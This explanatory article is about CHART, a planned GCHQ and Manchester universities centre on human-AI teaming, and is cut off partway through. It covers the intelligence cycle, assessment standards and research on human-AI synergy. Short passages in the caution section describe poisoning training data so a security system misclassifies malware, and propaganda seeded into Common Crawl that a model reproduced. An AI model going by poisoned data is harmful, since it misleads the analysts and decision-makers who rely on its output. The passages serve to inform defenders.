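# The GCHQ and Greater Manchester Centre for Human-AI Research and Technology (CHART)

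## What is GCHQ's new human-AI research centre?

The Centre for Human-AI Research and Technology (CHART) is a research centre on how people and artificial intelligence can work together. GCHQ, the UK's intelligence, security and cyber agency, is setting it up with the University of Manchester, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Salford, all in Greater Manchester in north-west England. National partners include the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The University of Manchester announced the centre on 23 November 2026 in *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre*. CHART has published no results so far.

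Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) began in 1919 as the Government Code and Cypher School and has its main site in Cheltenham, in the west of England. GCHQ describes its job on its *About us* page as providing intelligence, protecting information and informing government policy. The intelligence is mostly signals intelligence, which analysts get from communications and other electronic signals. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, does much of the protecting. GCHQ works with MI5, the domestic security service, and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, against "terrorism, cyber-attacks and espionage", according to *NCSC AI Security Architect* (2026), a GCHQ advert for a post in Manchester.

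In much of this work, an analyst reads or listens to material, judges what matters, and writes something that a minister, a military commander or a police force may act on. AI systems can now do parts of that job, and GCHQ has had a policy on using them for some years.

The two kinds of AI system that matter most here are language models and AI agents. A language model is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to a request. It can translate a message, summarise a long report or draft a paragraph of an assessment, and its mistakes read as fluently as its correct answers. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools and acting with limited supervision. To answer a question about a company, an agent might search four databases, open several hundred records, write a short program to compare them and produce a chart of who owns what. An analyst can check a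 translated sentence against the original, but the agent's chart is harder to check because the analyst did not see most of the choices that went into it.

### The five research priorities

The University of Manchester named five initial priorities for the centre: trust, understandable AI, shared understanding, human control and accountability, and the effects of AI on the workforce. The examples that follow are invented, but each describes an ordinary task for an analyst.

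Research on trust examines when people rely on an AI system and when they should. Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Suppose an analyst uses a language model to translate two hundred intercepted messages from a dialect she reads poorly, and in one of them the model mistranslates a delivery of medicine as a delivery of weapons. If she passes that on, she has relied on the model too much. If she catches the error and throws out the whole batch, she may also throw out a correct translation that gives the date of an attack. Making analysts trust AI more would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, so a centre that wants to improve trust has to measure both.

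Another problem is making AI understandable. A system might flag one email account out of ten thousand as probably belonging to a hostile hacking group, and the analyst wants to know why. The account might share a server with earlier attacks, which is decent evidence, or it might resemble the group's accounts only because its owner writes in Russian, which is very weak evidence. The alert looks the same in both cases, so without an explanation the analyst can only accept it or ignore it. A plausible explanation that does not match what the system actually did would be worse than none, because it would give the analyst unfounded confidence.

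Shared understanding means that the person and the AI understand the task in the same way. For example, an analyst asks an agent for everything on a shipping company before a noon meeting. He needs to know whether the company's owners have any link to a man under sanctions. A colleague who had sat through the morning's discussion would know to look for that, but the agent produces forty pages on the fleet and the accounts, with the ownership link on page thirty-one. The analyst can also misunderstand what the agent has done. If the agent had no access to one of the company registers and the analyst doesn't know it, he will take "no link found" to mean that no link exists.

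The fourth priority is human control and accountability, which covers the decisions a person should keep and who is responsible when they go wrong. Speed makes this difficult. During an attack on a hospital's network, an agent could block suspicious connections within seconds, while an analyst would need several minutes to check each one. Waiting for her approval would let the attack spread, but acting without it could cut the hospital off from its blood bank. If that happened, the responsibility might lie with the analyst, the manager who allowed the agent to act alone, or the team that built it. Requiring her to click "approve" each time may not settle who is responsible, because with three hundred requests an hour she would be approving things she had not read.

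The last priority covers effects on the workforce, which are likely to be the slowest to show. A new analyst might once have spent two years summarising raw reports, which is dull but teaches a person what normal traffic looks like. A language model can now write those summaries and clear the team's backlog. Some years later, the team will need senior people who can spot a bad summary, and it may have none because nobody learned how. The priority also covers more immediate questions about which jobs change, what training people need and whom an agency should recruit.

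The five priorities overlap. For example, a clear explanation can make an analyst trust a wrong answer, and an analyst who has lost her translation skills has little real control over a system that translates for her. Findings on one priority could therefore mislead if CHART's researchers study it separately from the others, and a trial that measured only speed or user satisfaction would miss most of what the priorities cover.

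### From research to tools

The University of Manchester presented the centre as a way to help government adopt AI responsibly and quickly, and said that the partners plan to work with industry to turn the research into tools. Responsibility and speed conflict somewhat, because a careful trial of how analysts use a system takes months, and the developer may well have replaced the system by the time the results are in. The research will be most useful to government where its findings about people still hold for the next generation of models.

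GCHQ has looked to companies in the region for tools before. In August 2021 it started a programme for businesses with HOST, a technology hub in Salford. According to Business Manchester's *GCHQ and HOST launch ground-breaking innovation programme to help North West businesses* (2021), its challenges included improving automated translation and transcription with AI, and helping people make sense of current events from openly available information. Both are close to an analyst's daily work. While that programme invited companies to bring technology to the agency, CHART plans to start with research on how people and AI systems work together, which is meant to lead to tools.

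CHART is being launched as responsibility for AI within government changes. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave the Cabinet Office the lead on AI adoption across the civil service. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems. *Machinery of Government changes*, a July government fact sheet, also announced an AI taskforce at the centre of government. GCHQ analysts and officials handling benefit claims face some of the same problems with language models, so the Cabinet Office is an obvious user of CHART's findings. It is unclear how the findings would reach it, particularly any that GCHQ classifies.

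### Why Greater Manchester

GCHQ's north-west operation has occupied Heron House, an office building in central Manchester, since 2019, as Sims reported in *No10 North opens for business at GCHQ's Heron House*. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said there that intelligence, cyber and science teams all work in the building. The city's Digital Security Hub, a £10 million project to bring companies, universities and government together, was planned for the same place, according to the Greater Manchester Combined Authority's *Manchester Digital Security Innovation Hub*.

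GCHQ's ties to the universities are nearly as old. In October 2021 it formed a partnership with the same three universities and Lancaster University. The University of Manchester's *North West Partnership for Security and Trust* describes the partnership as covering research, innovation, skills and public engagement. When the partners announced it that December, the University of Manchester (2021) said that GCHQ would publish its own research jointly with universities for the first time. GCHQ chose the four universities because they are close to one another, and it did not limit the partnership to one discipline. The University of Salford listed technology, behavioural sciences and criminology among the areas where the partners hoped to make faster progress.

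GCHQ's head of outreach for the north-west, identified only as Simon C, said in Times Higher Education's *GCHQ forms first research partnership with UK universities* (2021) that the agency could no longer rely on solving problems "in-house behind the metaphorical barbed wire", because it had a limited number of people and needed broader expertise. He also hoped the partnership might help with recruitment. His argument applies particularly well to CHART's subject. GCHQ can hire engineers to build an AI system, but studying whether analysts over-rely on it takes psychologists and social scientists, and universities have far more of those.

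The University of Manchester's release also made a case about regional growth, an aim the government shared in 2026. Burnham was Mayor of Greater Manchester before he became an MP again and then prime minister, as Dodsworth (2026) recounted in *New Government*. Within days of taking office he opened No10 North, a Manchester outpost of the prime minister's office responsible for local growth policy, in Heron House alongside GCHQ. Opposition politicians called the office a gimmick, Lawless (2026) reported in *Burnham caps busy first week as UK's new prime minister*, while Burnham called it "the nerve center for a rewired Britain". A GCHQ centre in Manchester fits what ministers now want, but none of this shows that the prime minister had a hand in CHART, and the partnership behind it is five years older than his government.

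Other AI projects started in the region in the same year. In June, UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, approved five Greater Manchester projects worth £50 million in total, including GROW AI and the Greater Data Accelerator, according to Prolific North's *£50m LIPF funding confirmed for five key Greater Manchester tech projects* (2026). On 1 December, a week after the CHART announcement, one of the centre's partners launched a charter to help small firms manage the risks of AI, described in Manchester Metropolitan University's *New ChallengeAI charter helps SMEs to adopt AI responsibly* (2026). The National Cyber Force, which carries out the UK's offensive cyber operations, has its headquarters further north, at Samlesbury in Lancashire. It calls the stretch from Manchester to Lancaster the North West Cyber Corridor.

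The regional case is stronger on practical grounds than on economic growth. Researchers who handle secret material cannot work on it from home, so it helps to have GCHQ staff and three universities within a few miles of each other. The claim about growth is harder to assess because the partners have given no public estimate of jobs or investment. A research centre employs few people by the standards of a city region, so any larger effect would have to come from companies that build and sell the tools.

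Danielle George, the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, spoke for the centre in the release, as did leaders of the universities. The adviser gives strategic advice on science and technology to government and the national security community, and GCHQ's director confirmed her appointment, according to techUK's *GCHQ appoints new Chief Scientific Advisor for National Security* (2025). George is also a professor of radio frequency engineering and an associate vice president at the University of Manchester, as the official biography, *Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security*, records. She took up the government post in April 2025 on a three-year secondment and still works for the university one day a week, on teaching programmes, according to the University of Manchester's *Professor Dan George to take up GCHQ role* (2025). Her ties to both sides reflect how close the partners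 already are and make her well placed to connect them, but they also mean that her support for CHART is not independent.

### What is not public

As of early December 2026, CHART's budget, director, staff size, planned duration, location and publication rules do not appear to be public.

Intelligence agencies routinely withhold some of this information. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies for Parliament, gives headcounts for some of the bodies it covers but states in its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) that it cannot do so for all of them. GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 each prepare full annual accounts but do not publish them, for national security reasons. The state's chief auditor checks the accounts and the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee can see them, as the *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* explains. GCHQ's share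 of the centre's cost may therefore never be published. National security is a weaker reason for withholding the total cost or the name of an academic director. In April 2026 the University of Portsmouth announced a project on human-AI teams in security decisions, and its announcement, *Research explores how humans and AI can work together as effective teams* (2026), named the project's lead, the psychologist Lorraine Hope, and gave its funding as £60,000.

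The best clue to CHART's scale is a University of Manchester job advert, *Research Fellowship in Human AI-Teaming* (2026), which invited applications in August for up to three fellowships on how people and AI "can and should work together". The same three universities host the fellowships, with support from "the UK Government". The fellowships are probably connected to CHART, though the advert does not mention CHART or GCHQ.

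If the three fellows are to be CHART's first researchers, the centre is starting small, with fewer fellows than priorities. The posts pay between £37,694 and £46,049 a year, so the three salaries total at most about £138,000 a year before other costs. The contracts run to March 2028 with a possible extension, which is long enough for experiments on trust or explanations but short for studying how analysts' skills change over a career. Each fellow will be based at one of the universities and must be in Manchester several days a week. Heron House would be a natural place for any secret work, though nobody has said publicly that CHART will use it.

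According to the advert, fellows revise their research proposals in consultation with government colleagues and need national security clearance. Some of their work will take the usual academic form, and they should try to publish it in journals, "subject to approval from the government sponsor". Other work may be classified and restricted to the government and its partner organisations. The partners have not yet said whether the same terms will apply to other academics who work with CHART, or on what grounds a sponsor could refuse approval.

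## How is AI used in intelligence work?

Some of CHART's research may be classified, but the process the UK uses to turn a question into an intelligence assessment is public. Officials call it the intelligence cycle, and it has four stages: tasking, collection, analysis and assessment, and dissemination. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes the cycle. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, produced the study for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers. The stages overlap in practice, but following an invented phone call through them shows where AI is used.

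### One phone call through the cycle

The cycle starts with tasking, when ministers and senior officials decide what they need to know. If they ask whether a hostile state is buying drone engines through front companies, a language model could suggest company names and part numbers to look for. But Hughes and colleagues expected AI to affect the intelligence itself only from the next stage onwards.

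During collection, GCHQ intercepts a call between two freight brokers, along with a vast amount of other traffic, most of which no person ever sees. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020) summarises a 2016 account of how GCHQ handled this traffic, by David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. In his account, GCHQ chose which communications links to intercept, discarded the traffic least likely to be useful and ran searches on the rest. Analysts then opened only the results that looked most promising. A simple search finds the brokers' call only if an analyst already has a name or number to look for. A machine-learning system could pick out the call because it resembles calls that were useful before. It could also rank the call too low, and then no analyst would know it existed.

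If the call gets through, software can transcribe it, match one of the voices to an earlier recording and translate the conversation into English. Babuta and colleagues saw potential in all three uses at a time when GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, was a notable advance. The tools have improved a lot since then, but an analyst who doesn't speak the brokers' language still can't check the translation herself.

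The next stage is analysis and assessment. Analysis means fitting separate reports together, and assessment means choosing between possible meanings, according to extracts from an official 2004 review published by The Independent. In analysis, an AI agent could connect a broker's number to a company register, a bank transfer and a ship's route within minutes. Assessment is harder to hand over to AI. The engines might be for drones or farm machinery, and the answer may depend on satellite images, a human source or a trade magazine. All-source analysis combines secret and open information into one assessment for decision-makers. A language model can help by summarising fifty reports, suggesting an explanation the team has missed or drafting a paragraph, but the analyst still has to decide which explanation the evidence supports.

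At the dissemination stage, the finished assessment goes to a minister, who may read only a page or two. A language model can summarise it, but small changes in wording matter because UK analysts use a fixed scale of phrases, the Probability Yardstick, to express how likely something is. A summary that changes "likely" to "highly likely" changes the judgement. The minister may not know that AI was used. Hughes and colleagues use the term "AI-enriched intelligence" for anything derived wholly or partly from machine learning or a language model, which includes an assessment that draws on a single machine-translated phone call.

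People who rely on an AI's output often haven't used the AI themselves. If a model mistranslates "pumps" as "engines", the mistake passes to both the all-source analyst and the minister. CHART's work on trust would miss many of these people if it studied only the analysts who use the AI directly.

### The standards for an assessment

The UK has written standards for intelligence assessments largely because of a failure before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior body responsible for these assessments. Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence found that the dossier did not make the committee's warnings about weak evidence clear enough. Because the dossier carried the committee's name, "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear". The UK Government's official response,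 *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), includes his conclusions.

Butler also found that the committee's assessments on plague relied on old evidence and doubtful intelligence instead of current information. An AI model trained on past assessments could repeat that mistake automatically. Hughes and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system trained on old military intelligence keeps producing the threat levels of the past.

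The government responded to Butler by enlarging the committee's assessments staff by about a third, adding a team to challenge its drafts and creating a professional head for intelligence analysts. That office, now the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), sets the Common Analytical Standards. Under these standards, assessments should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely (PHIA, 2025).

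PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* explains that the standards apply to members of the government's intelligence analysis profession who do all-source assessment. Much of GCHQ's work comes earlier in the intelligence cycle, so an analyst who has to meet the standards may depend on a translation or ranking from a system she has never seen.

AI makes several of the standards harder to meet. To keep an assessment auditable, analysts should reference the main evidence for each judgement and record the methods they used. Suppose one model translates the brokers' call, a second summarises it with forty others and a third gives the company a risk score. The analyst can cite the score in a footnote, but she may be unable to trace it to a sentence in the call. But good software could improve on current practice, since an agent that logs every search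 leaves a fuller record than a person working from memory.

PHIA defines independence as freedom from external or political influence. Hughes and colleagues extend this to cover bias in a model's training data and analysts' reluctance to challenge a machine. For example, an analyst might ask a model for the history of a border dispute, and the model, trained mostly on one country's newspapers, might give that country's version as fact. Her assessment would then favour that country even though no minister had put pressure on her.

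Rigour includes testing competing explanations. If developers trained a sorting system on cases where engines travelled by sea, it may keep showing the analyst messages about ships and never those about a railway. Hughes and colleagues compare this to searching the same haystack repeatedly. The analyst could reach the wrong conclusion even if she weighed the evidence she saw perfectly.

Checking an AI's work properly can delay an assessment. A model can translate three hundred messages in minutes, but a linguist who needs two minutes to check each one will take ten hours. A team could instead check a random sample, or only the messages that matter most to the judgement. CHART could test which method catches the most serious errors per hour of checking, and the answer might well hold for later models.

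### GCHQ's public position

GCHQ has said far more in public about AI's potential uses than about its current ones. In January 2019 Paul Killworth, a GCHQ deputy director, spoke on the record about AI's potential at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, according to RUSI's *A New Generation of Intelligence*. GCHQ then commissioned the RUSI review that Babuta and colleagues published in April 2020.

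Babuta and colleagues interviewed people across the agencies in confidence. They left out or edited some material in consultation with their partners, but said this did not influence the conclusions. They found no use of AI that could replace human judgement, and recommended "augmented intelligence" systems that gather information and flag important items for a person to review.

GCHQ's 2021 paper on the ethics of AI, *Pioneering a New National Security*, lists many possible uses, including mapping trafficking networks, following payments, spotting grooming in chat rooms and detecting fake videos. The paper presents nearly all of them as things AI "could" do. GCHQ acknowledged that cyber defence might have to move too fast for human review. It also reported that some resources were already in place, including a lab for AI prototypes and a growing group of data scientists.

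GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, Madeleine Alessandri, sounded more urgent in their 2024 foreword to the CETaS study. They wrote that AI was "not new" to GCHQ, but warned that "we risk drowning in data" if the agencies failed to use it on the growing mass of material.

The public signs of AI use in intelligence work in 2026 are CHART, which is still a plan for research, and the Manchester job advert for an AI security architect. That job title suggests protecting AI systems more than using them for analysis.

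Fairly little is documented about GCHQ's use of AI. The agency filters intercepted data automatically, though this need not involve AI. It also employs AI specialists and uses AI in some form. It does not appear to have published which language models its analysts use, what material they use them on, or the error rates. CHART's researchers may see some of this information, but without a published baseline, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the centre has improved anything.

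### The case for using AI

The main reason to use AI is the volume of data. GCHQ cited an estimate that the world's data almost doubles every two years. At that rate the total grows about thirtyfold in a decade, and no agency can hire thirty times as many analysts. Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI could also breach the standards, under which an assessment should draw on all relevant information. They cite a 2019 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that AI could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research. Deloitte made that projection before today's language models existed.

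Opponents' use of AI adds to the pressure. Babuta and colleagues thought that the most capable hostile states were probably already developing AI for attacks, without comparable legal limits. They described malware that keeps changing its appearance to avoid detection, and automated messages tailored to each victim. Defenders will be too slow against either if a person has to examine every suspicious file.

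American practitioners largely accept the case for AI. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, between April and July 2026. When asked which national security functions could benefit most from AI, 78 per cent chose cybersecurity and defence, 73 per cent chose intelligence analysis and early warning, and 34 per cent chose the next most popular answer, scientific and military innovation. In the same survey, 72 per cent ranked hostile use of AI among the top three threats, and 59 per cent named slow response as one of the biggest gaps in defences. Most respondents (80 per cent) also thought that AI systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field would arrive by 2035. In 2020, Babuta and colleagues had judged such systems to be many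 decades away.

Among respondents, 39 per cent put people gradually handing over control to AI in their top three threats. In written answers, some called current models unreliable, and others complained that the government could not test AI systems independently of the companies selling them.

The survey is weaker evidence about GCHQ than about the US government. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks. All of them were in the US, and 87 per cent had worked for its government. Only 16 per cent, about eighteen people, named intelligence as an area of expertise. Respondents gave opinions about what AI could do, and the survey did not measure whether AI had made any assessment more accurate.

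### The case for caution

An AI system can get worse without anyone changing it. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models lost accuracy over time in 91 per cent of cases, as new data came to differ from the training data. For instance, the brokers might start calling engines "parcels", and a system that sorted their calls well in January could miss them by June. The analyst would see fewer alerts and could mistake this for a drop in the brokers' business.

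When a system searches for something rare, most of its alarms can be false even if it is very accurate. Suppose one person in 100,000 is planning an attack, and a system flags 99 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of everyone else. In a population of ten million, it would flag 99 of the 100 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

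Real systems would probably do much worse than this, because there have been few terrorist attacks to learn from and the attackers have had little in common. Babuta and colleagues concluded that agencies should not try to predict individual behaviour with AI, but supported using it to bring together information about a person for an analyst to review.

Intelligence work also differs from most uses of AI because the people under study may be trying to fool the analyst. Babuta and colleagues described how an attacker could corrupt training data to make a security system treat a piece of malware as harmless. With language models, an opponent may only have to publish false stories where developers will collect them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount an investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies disinformation. The lab examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages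 that many developers use for training. It found that the archive's English-language items from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites, rose from 37 to about 40,000 in the year to November 2025. The lab also got Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to reproduce a Russian disinformation article about biological laboratories almost word for word.

This shows that propaganda reaches training data, but not that models repeat it when an analyst asks an ordinary question. Meta released Llama 3.1 before the surge of Pravda items, so the surge can't explain what the lab got the model to write.

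Fake images are a more immediate problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in July 2026 Google briefly offered a tool in Google Earth that could generate satellite pictures. Within a day, fabricated images of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, appeared. An analyst might find a news article about such a fire, a language model's summary that supports it and a matching picture, and take them for three separate sources when all three could come from the same opponent.

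CHART could include deception in its experiments by planting false documents among real ones. A trial that used only genuine documents would make both the AI and the analysts look more reliable than they would be against an opponent trying to deceive them.

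## Do people and AI do better together than alone?

People working with an AI system usually do better than they do without it, but often worse than the AI would alone. The first comparison measures augmentation, the team's score minus the person's solo score. The second is part of measuring synergy, the team's score minus the higher of the person's and the AI's solo scores.

Suppose an analyst scores 60 on a test, an AI scores 80 and the two together score 75. Augmentation is then +15 and synergy is −5. A manager who tested only the analyst, with and without the AI, would see a gain of 15 points and probably buy the AI, without finding out that it would have scored 80 alone.

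### A worked example with 100 reports

Suppose a team has to decide whether each of 100 reports is relevant to an investigation, yes or no. Working separately, the analyst judges 80 correctly and the AI judges 90 correctly. Their answers overlap like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst right** | 74 | 6 |
| **Analyst wrong** | 16 | 4 |

They give the same answer on 78 reports and disagree on 22. If the analyst always knew whose answer to use, the team would get 74 + 6 + 16 = 96 right. The team can't do better than that by choosing between their answers, because both are wrong about the other four.

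In practice she has to judge each disagreement without knowing the answer. If she picks the right side 70 per cent of the time, she gets 15.4 of the 22 right on average, and the team scores 89.4. That is 9.4 points more than she would score alone and 0.6 points less than the AI would.

The AI is right in 16 of the 22 disagreements, or about 73 per cent, so she could match the AI and reach 90 just by accepting its answer every time. Her own choices produce synergy only if she picks the right side in more than 16.

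All the possible synergy here comes from the six reports that only the analyst gets right. Perhaps they all involve a slang term that she knows and the AI doesn't. If she overruled the AI on those six and accepted its answer on the rest, the team would score 96. But if the AI still scored 90 and was right about every report she judged correctly, the team could score no more than 90. An agency choosing an AI to work with analysts should therefore look at which mistakes it makes as well as how many.

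The analyst has to judge all 100 reports herself to find the 22 disagreements, so even a team score of 91 might not justify the extra hours.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and mid-2023. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, each of which had to report how well people and the AI did alone and together. The results are still the broadest evidence on synergy, but the period ended only a few months after ChatGPT came out, so they are best read as a record of earlier AI.

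The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted the results into a common unit called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread. It includes a small correction because the plain calculation exaggerates differences in experiments with few participants. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored about 2.3 points below the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

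Across 370 effect sizes, average synergy was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) and average augmentation was +0.64. The true figure for augmentation may be lower, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured studies in which AI helped people. They found no such signs for synergy.

The results varied enormously between experiments and depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Synergy averaged +0.46 when people were better and −0.54 when the AI was better. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design for two tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues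 suggest that the pattern arises because people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI, but they did not test this directly.

The type of task also mattered. Synergy averaged −0.27 when people chose between fixed options and +0.19 when they created something. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives classifying deepfakes and diagnosing patients as examples of choice tasks, and summarising social media posts as an example of a creative task. The difference between the two kinds was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not. That gain was based on only 34 effect sizes, and its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48.

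At GCHQ, sorting intercepted calls would count as a decision task and drafting a summary as a creative task. But a summary for a minister contains many small decisions about wording, and a reader could rate the text highly without noticing that one of them is wrong. It would therefore be risky to conclude that AI helps with summaries and harms sorting.

In nearly all the experiments, the AI made a suggestion and the person then made the final decision. Only three divided the work in advance, giving some parts to the person and others to the AI. Their average synergy was +0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be negative.

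Two later experiments suggest how such a division might work. Alex Moehring, a management researcher at Purdue University, described them in an interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025). In one, more than 225 radiologists used an AI that was better than about three-quarters of them at reading chest X-rays, but it did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing its assessment made them more accurate when the AI was confident, especially that a patient was healthy, and less accurate when it was uncertain. In the other, fact-checkers with an AI did worse than the AI alone on the statements it was most confident about, mainly because they overrated their own knowledge.

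An agency could therefore let a system sort the messages it classifies with high confidence and pass the rest to an analyst without showing her its score. CHART could use genuine messages and some deceptive ones to compare this with the usual arrangement, in which the analyst sees a score for every message. Moehring also suggested training AI to focus on information that people overlook. In the example of the 100 reports, that could raise the best possible team score even if the AI's own score stayed at 90.

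### Learning when to overrule the AI

Some of the poor results may reflect the design of the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the same 74 studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026, first posted in December 2025). The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so they had little chance to learn where the AI was weak.

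Only ten of the studies included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. Average synergy was +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the gap was wider, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The −0.31 was clearly below zero, but the +0.30 came from only 24 effect sizes and could still be zero or slightly negative.

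None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped people. However, Berger and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for the factors in the original meta-analysis. In the three studies for which they had case-by-case data, people learned to follow a better-performing AI over time only when they had useful information about its performance.

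Feedback is often hard to get in intelligence work. A linguist can tell an analyst within an hour that a translation was wrong, but an analyst who judges that a foreign government is bluffing may wait years to find out whether she was right, or never find out. Even when events seem to show whether she was right, the government may have changed its plans after her assessment.

CHART could avoid some of these problems by using closed cases. Analysts could work through old reports with an AI and give their answers. The researchers could then tell a random half of the analysts what investigators later established, and test both groups on new cases. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback. The model must not have seen the old cases in training, or its score would be too high.

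### Newer experiments with language models

In most of the experiments in the meta-analysis, people chose between fixed options. With a language model, people can ask questions, argue with an answer and request a new draft, which is closer to how an analyst would use AI now.

Forecasting is a useful test because it resembles intelligence assessment and the right answers eventually become known. In *AI-augmented predictions* (2025), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions. Some could consult a language model set up to give high-quality forecasting advice. Others had one designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before). A control group used a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions.

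Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent compared with the control group. Surprisingly, the deliberately flawed one helped nearly as much as the good one. People may have corrected for its overconfidence, or any discussion with a capable model may have made them think harder. One question had an outsized effect on the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the flawed one by 29 per cent, so the quality of the advice may matter more than the main result suggests.

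These figures show the benefit of a better assistant over a weaker one. They are close to a measure of augmentation, but they don't show whether people improved on the model's own forecasts. This matters to an agency because, if the model forecasts better alone, analysts' time may be better spent choosing questions and finding evidence the model lacks.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, June 2026) reports a field experiment on a larger change in how people work, run at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. Between May and July 2024, 791 of the company's professionals each spent a day developing an idea for a real business problem. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Expert evaluators then scored the ideas without knowing who had used AI.

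Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. AI also made up for some missing expertise. Without it, technical staff working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with it their proposals were similar.

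This could matter to a small intelligence team. A linguist working on the drone-engine case may not know which engine parts have military uses, and she could get help from a model instead of waiting for an engineer. But an engineer might notice that she was asking the wrong question, and the experiment's quality scores might not capture that.

People with AI were worse at choosing between their ideas. Each person or pair produced five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, and AI users about 37 per cent of the time. The AI users' ideas were good enough on average that their final choices still scored higher. In intelligence, better average ideas might not make up for worse choices. An analyst with five good explanations for a ship's route still has to decide which one is true, and a wrong explanation is of little use even if it is well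 written.

The experiment had no group in which AI worked alone, so it could measure augmentation but not synergy. Many participants took more than three-quarters of their final text from GPT-4. They may have guided it skilfully, or it might have produced much the same proposals without them.

### Will synergy survive better models?

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and the 100 reports show why this could make synergy harder to achieve. Suppose a new version of the AI gets 97 reports right while the analyst still gets 80. Both would then be right on 79 reports, only the analyst on 1, only the AI on 18, and neither on 2.

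If the analyst still picks the right side in 70 per cent of disagreements, the team scores 92.3. Augmentation rises from 9.4 points to 12.3, but synergy falls from −0.6 to −4.7. To match the AI, she would now have to pick the right side about 95 per cent of the time. A trial that compared only analysts with and without the tool would make the upgrade look like a success, even though the team would get nearly five more answers right by always following the AI. If she learned to defer to the better model more often, the team's score would approach 97, but she would contribute very little to it.

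The meta-analysis fits this reasoning, since synergy was negative where the AI alone did better than people alone. For narrow tasks with clear answers, synergy will probably shrink, and often disappear, as models improve.

Synergy is more likely where the person and the AI have different information. An analyst may know that a source has lied before, while the model has read ten thousand shipping records that she will never open. A better model can't make up for a fact it has never received. An agency could give the model access to more secret files, but might have good security reasons not to. Vaccaro and colleagues left out experiments on tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, so their average doesn't cover some of the work where a partnership might be most useful.

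A simple average can also hide the value of a person who prevents rare but serious mistakes. Suppose the AI alone makes eight false alarms and misses two attack warnings, while the analyst and AI together make twelve false alarms and miss nothing. The AI alone makes fewer errors, but if one missed warning does as much harm as 20 false alarms, its errors do as much harm as 48 false alarms, compared with the team's 12. Before a trial starts, CHART's researchers would need to agree with GCHQ on how much weight to give each kind of error, because deciding afterwards would let them choose weights that favoured the result they wanted.

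The law or an agency's own rules may also require a person to make some decisions, however good the AI is. For those decisions, augmentation is the more useful measure, because using the AI alone isn't an option.

### Evidence from government offices

The UK government has tested AI tools with thousands of its staff, mostly Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. In the largest trial, 20,000 employees in 12 organisations had access to Copilot from the end of September to December 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

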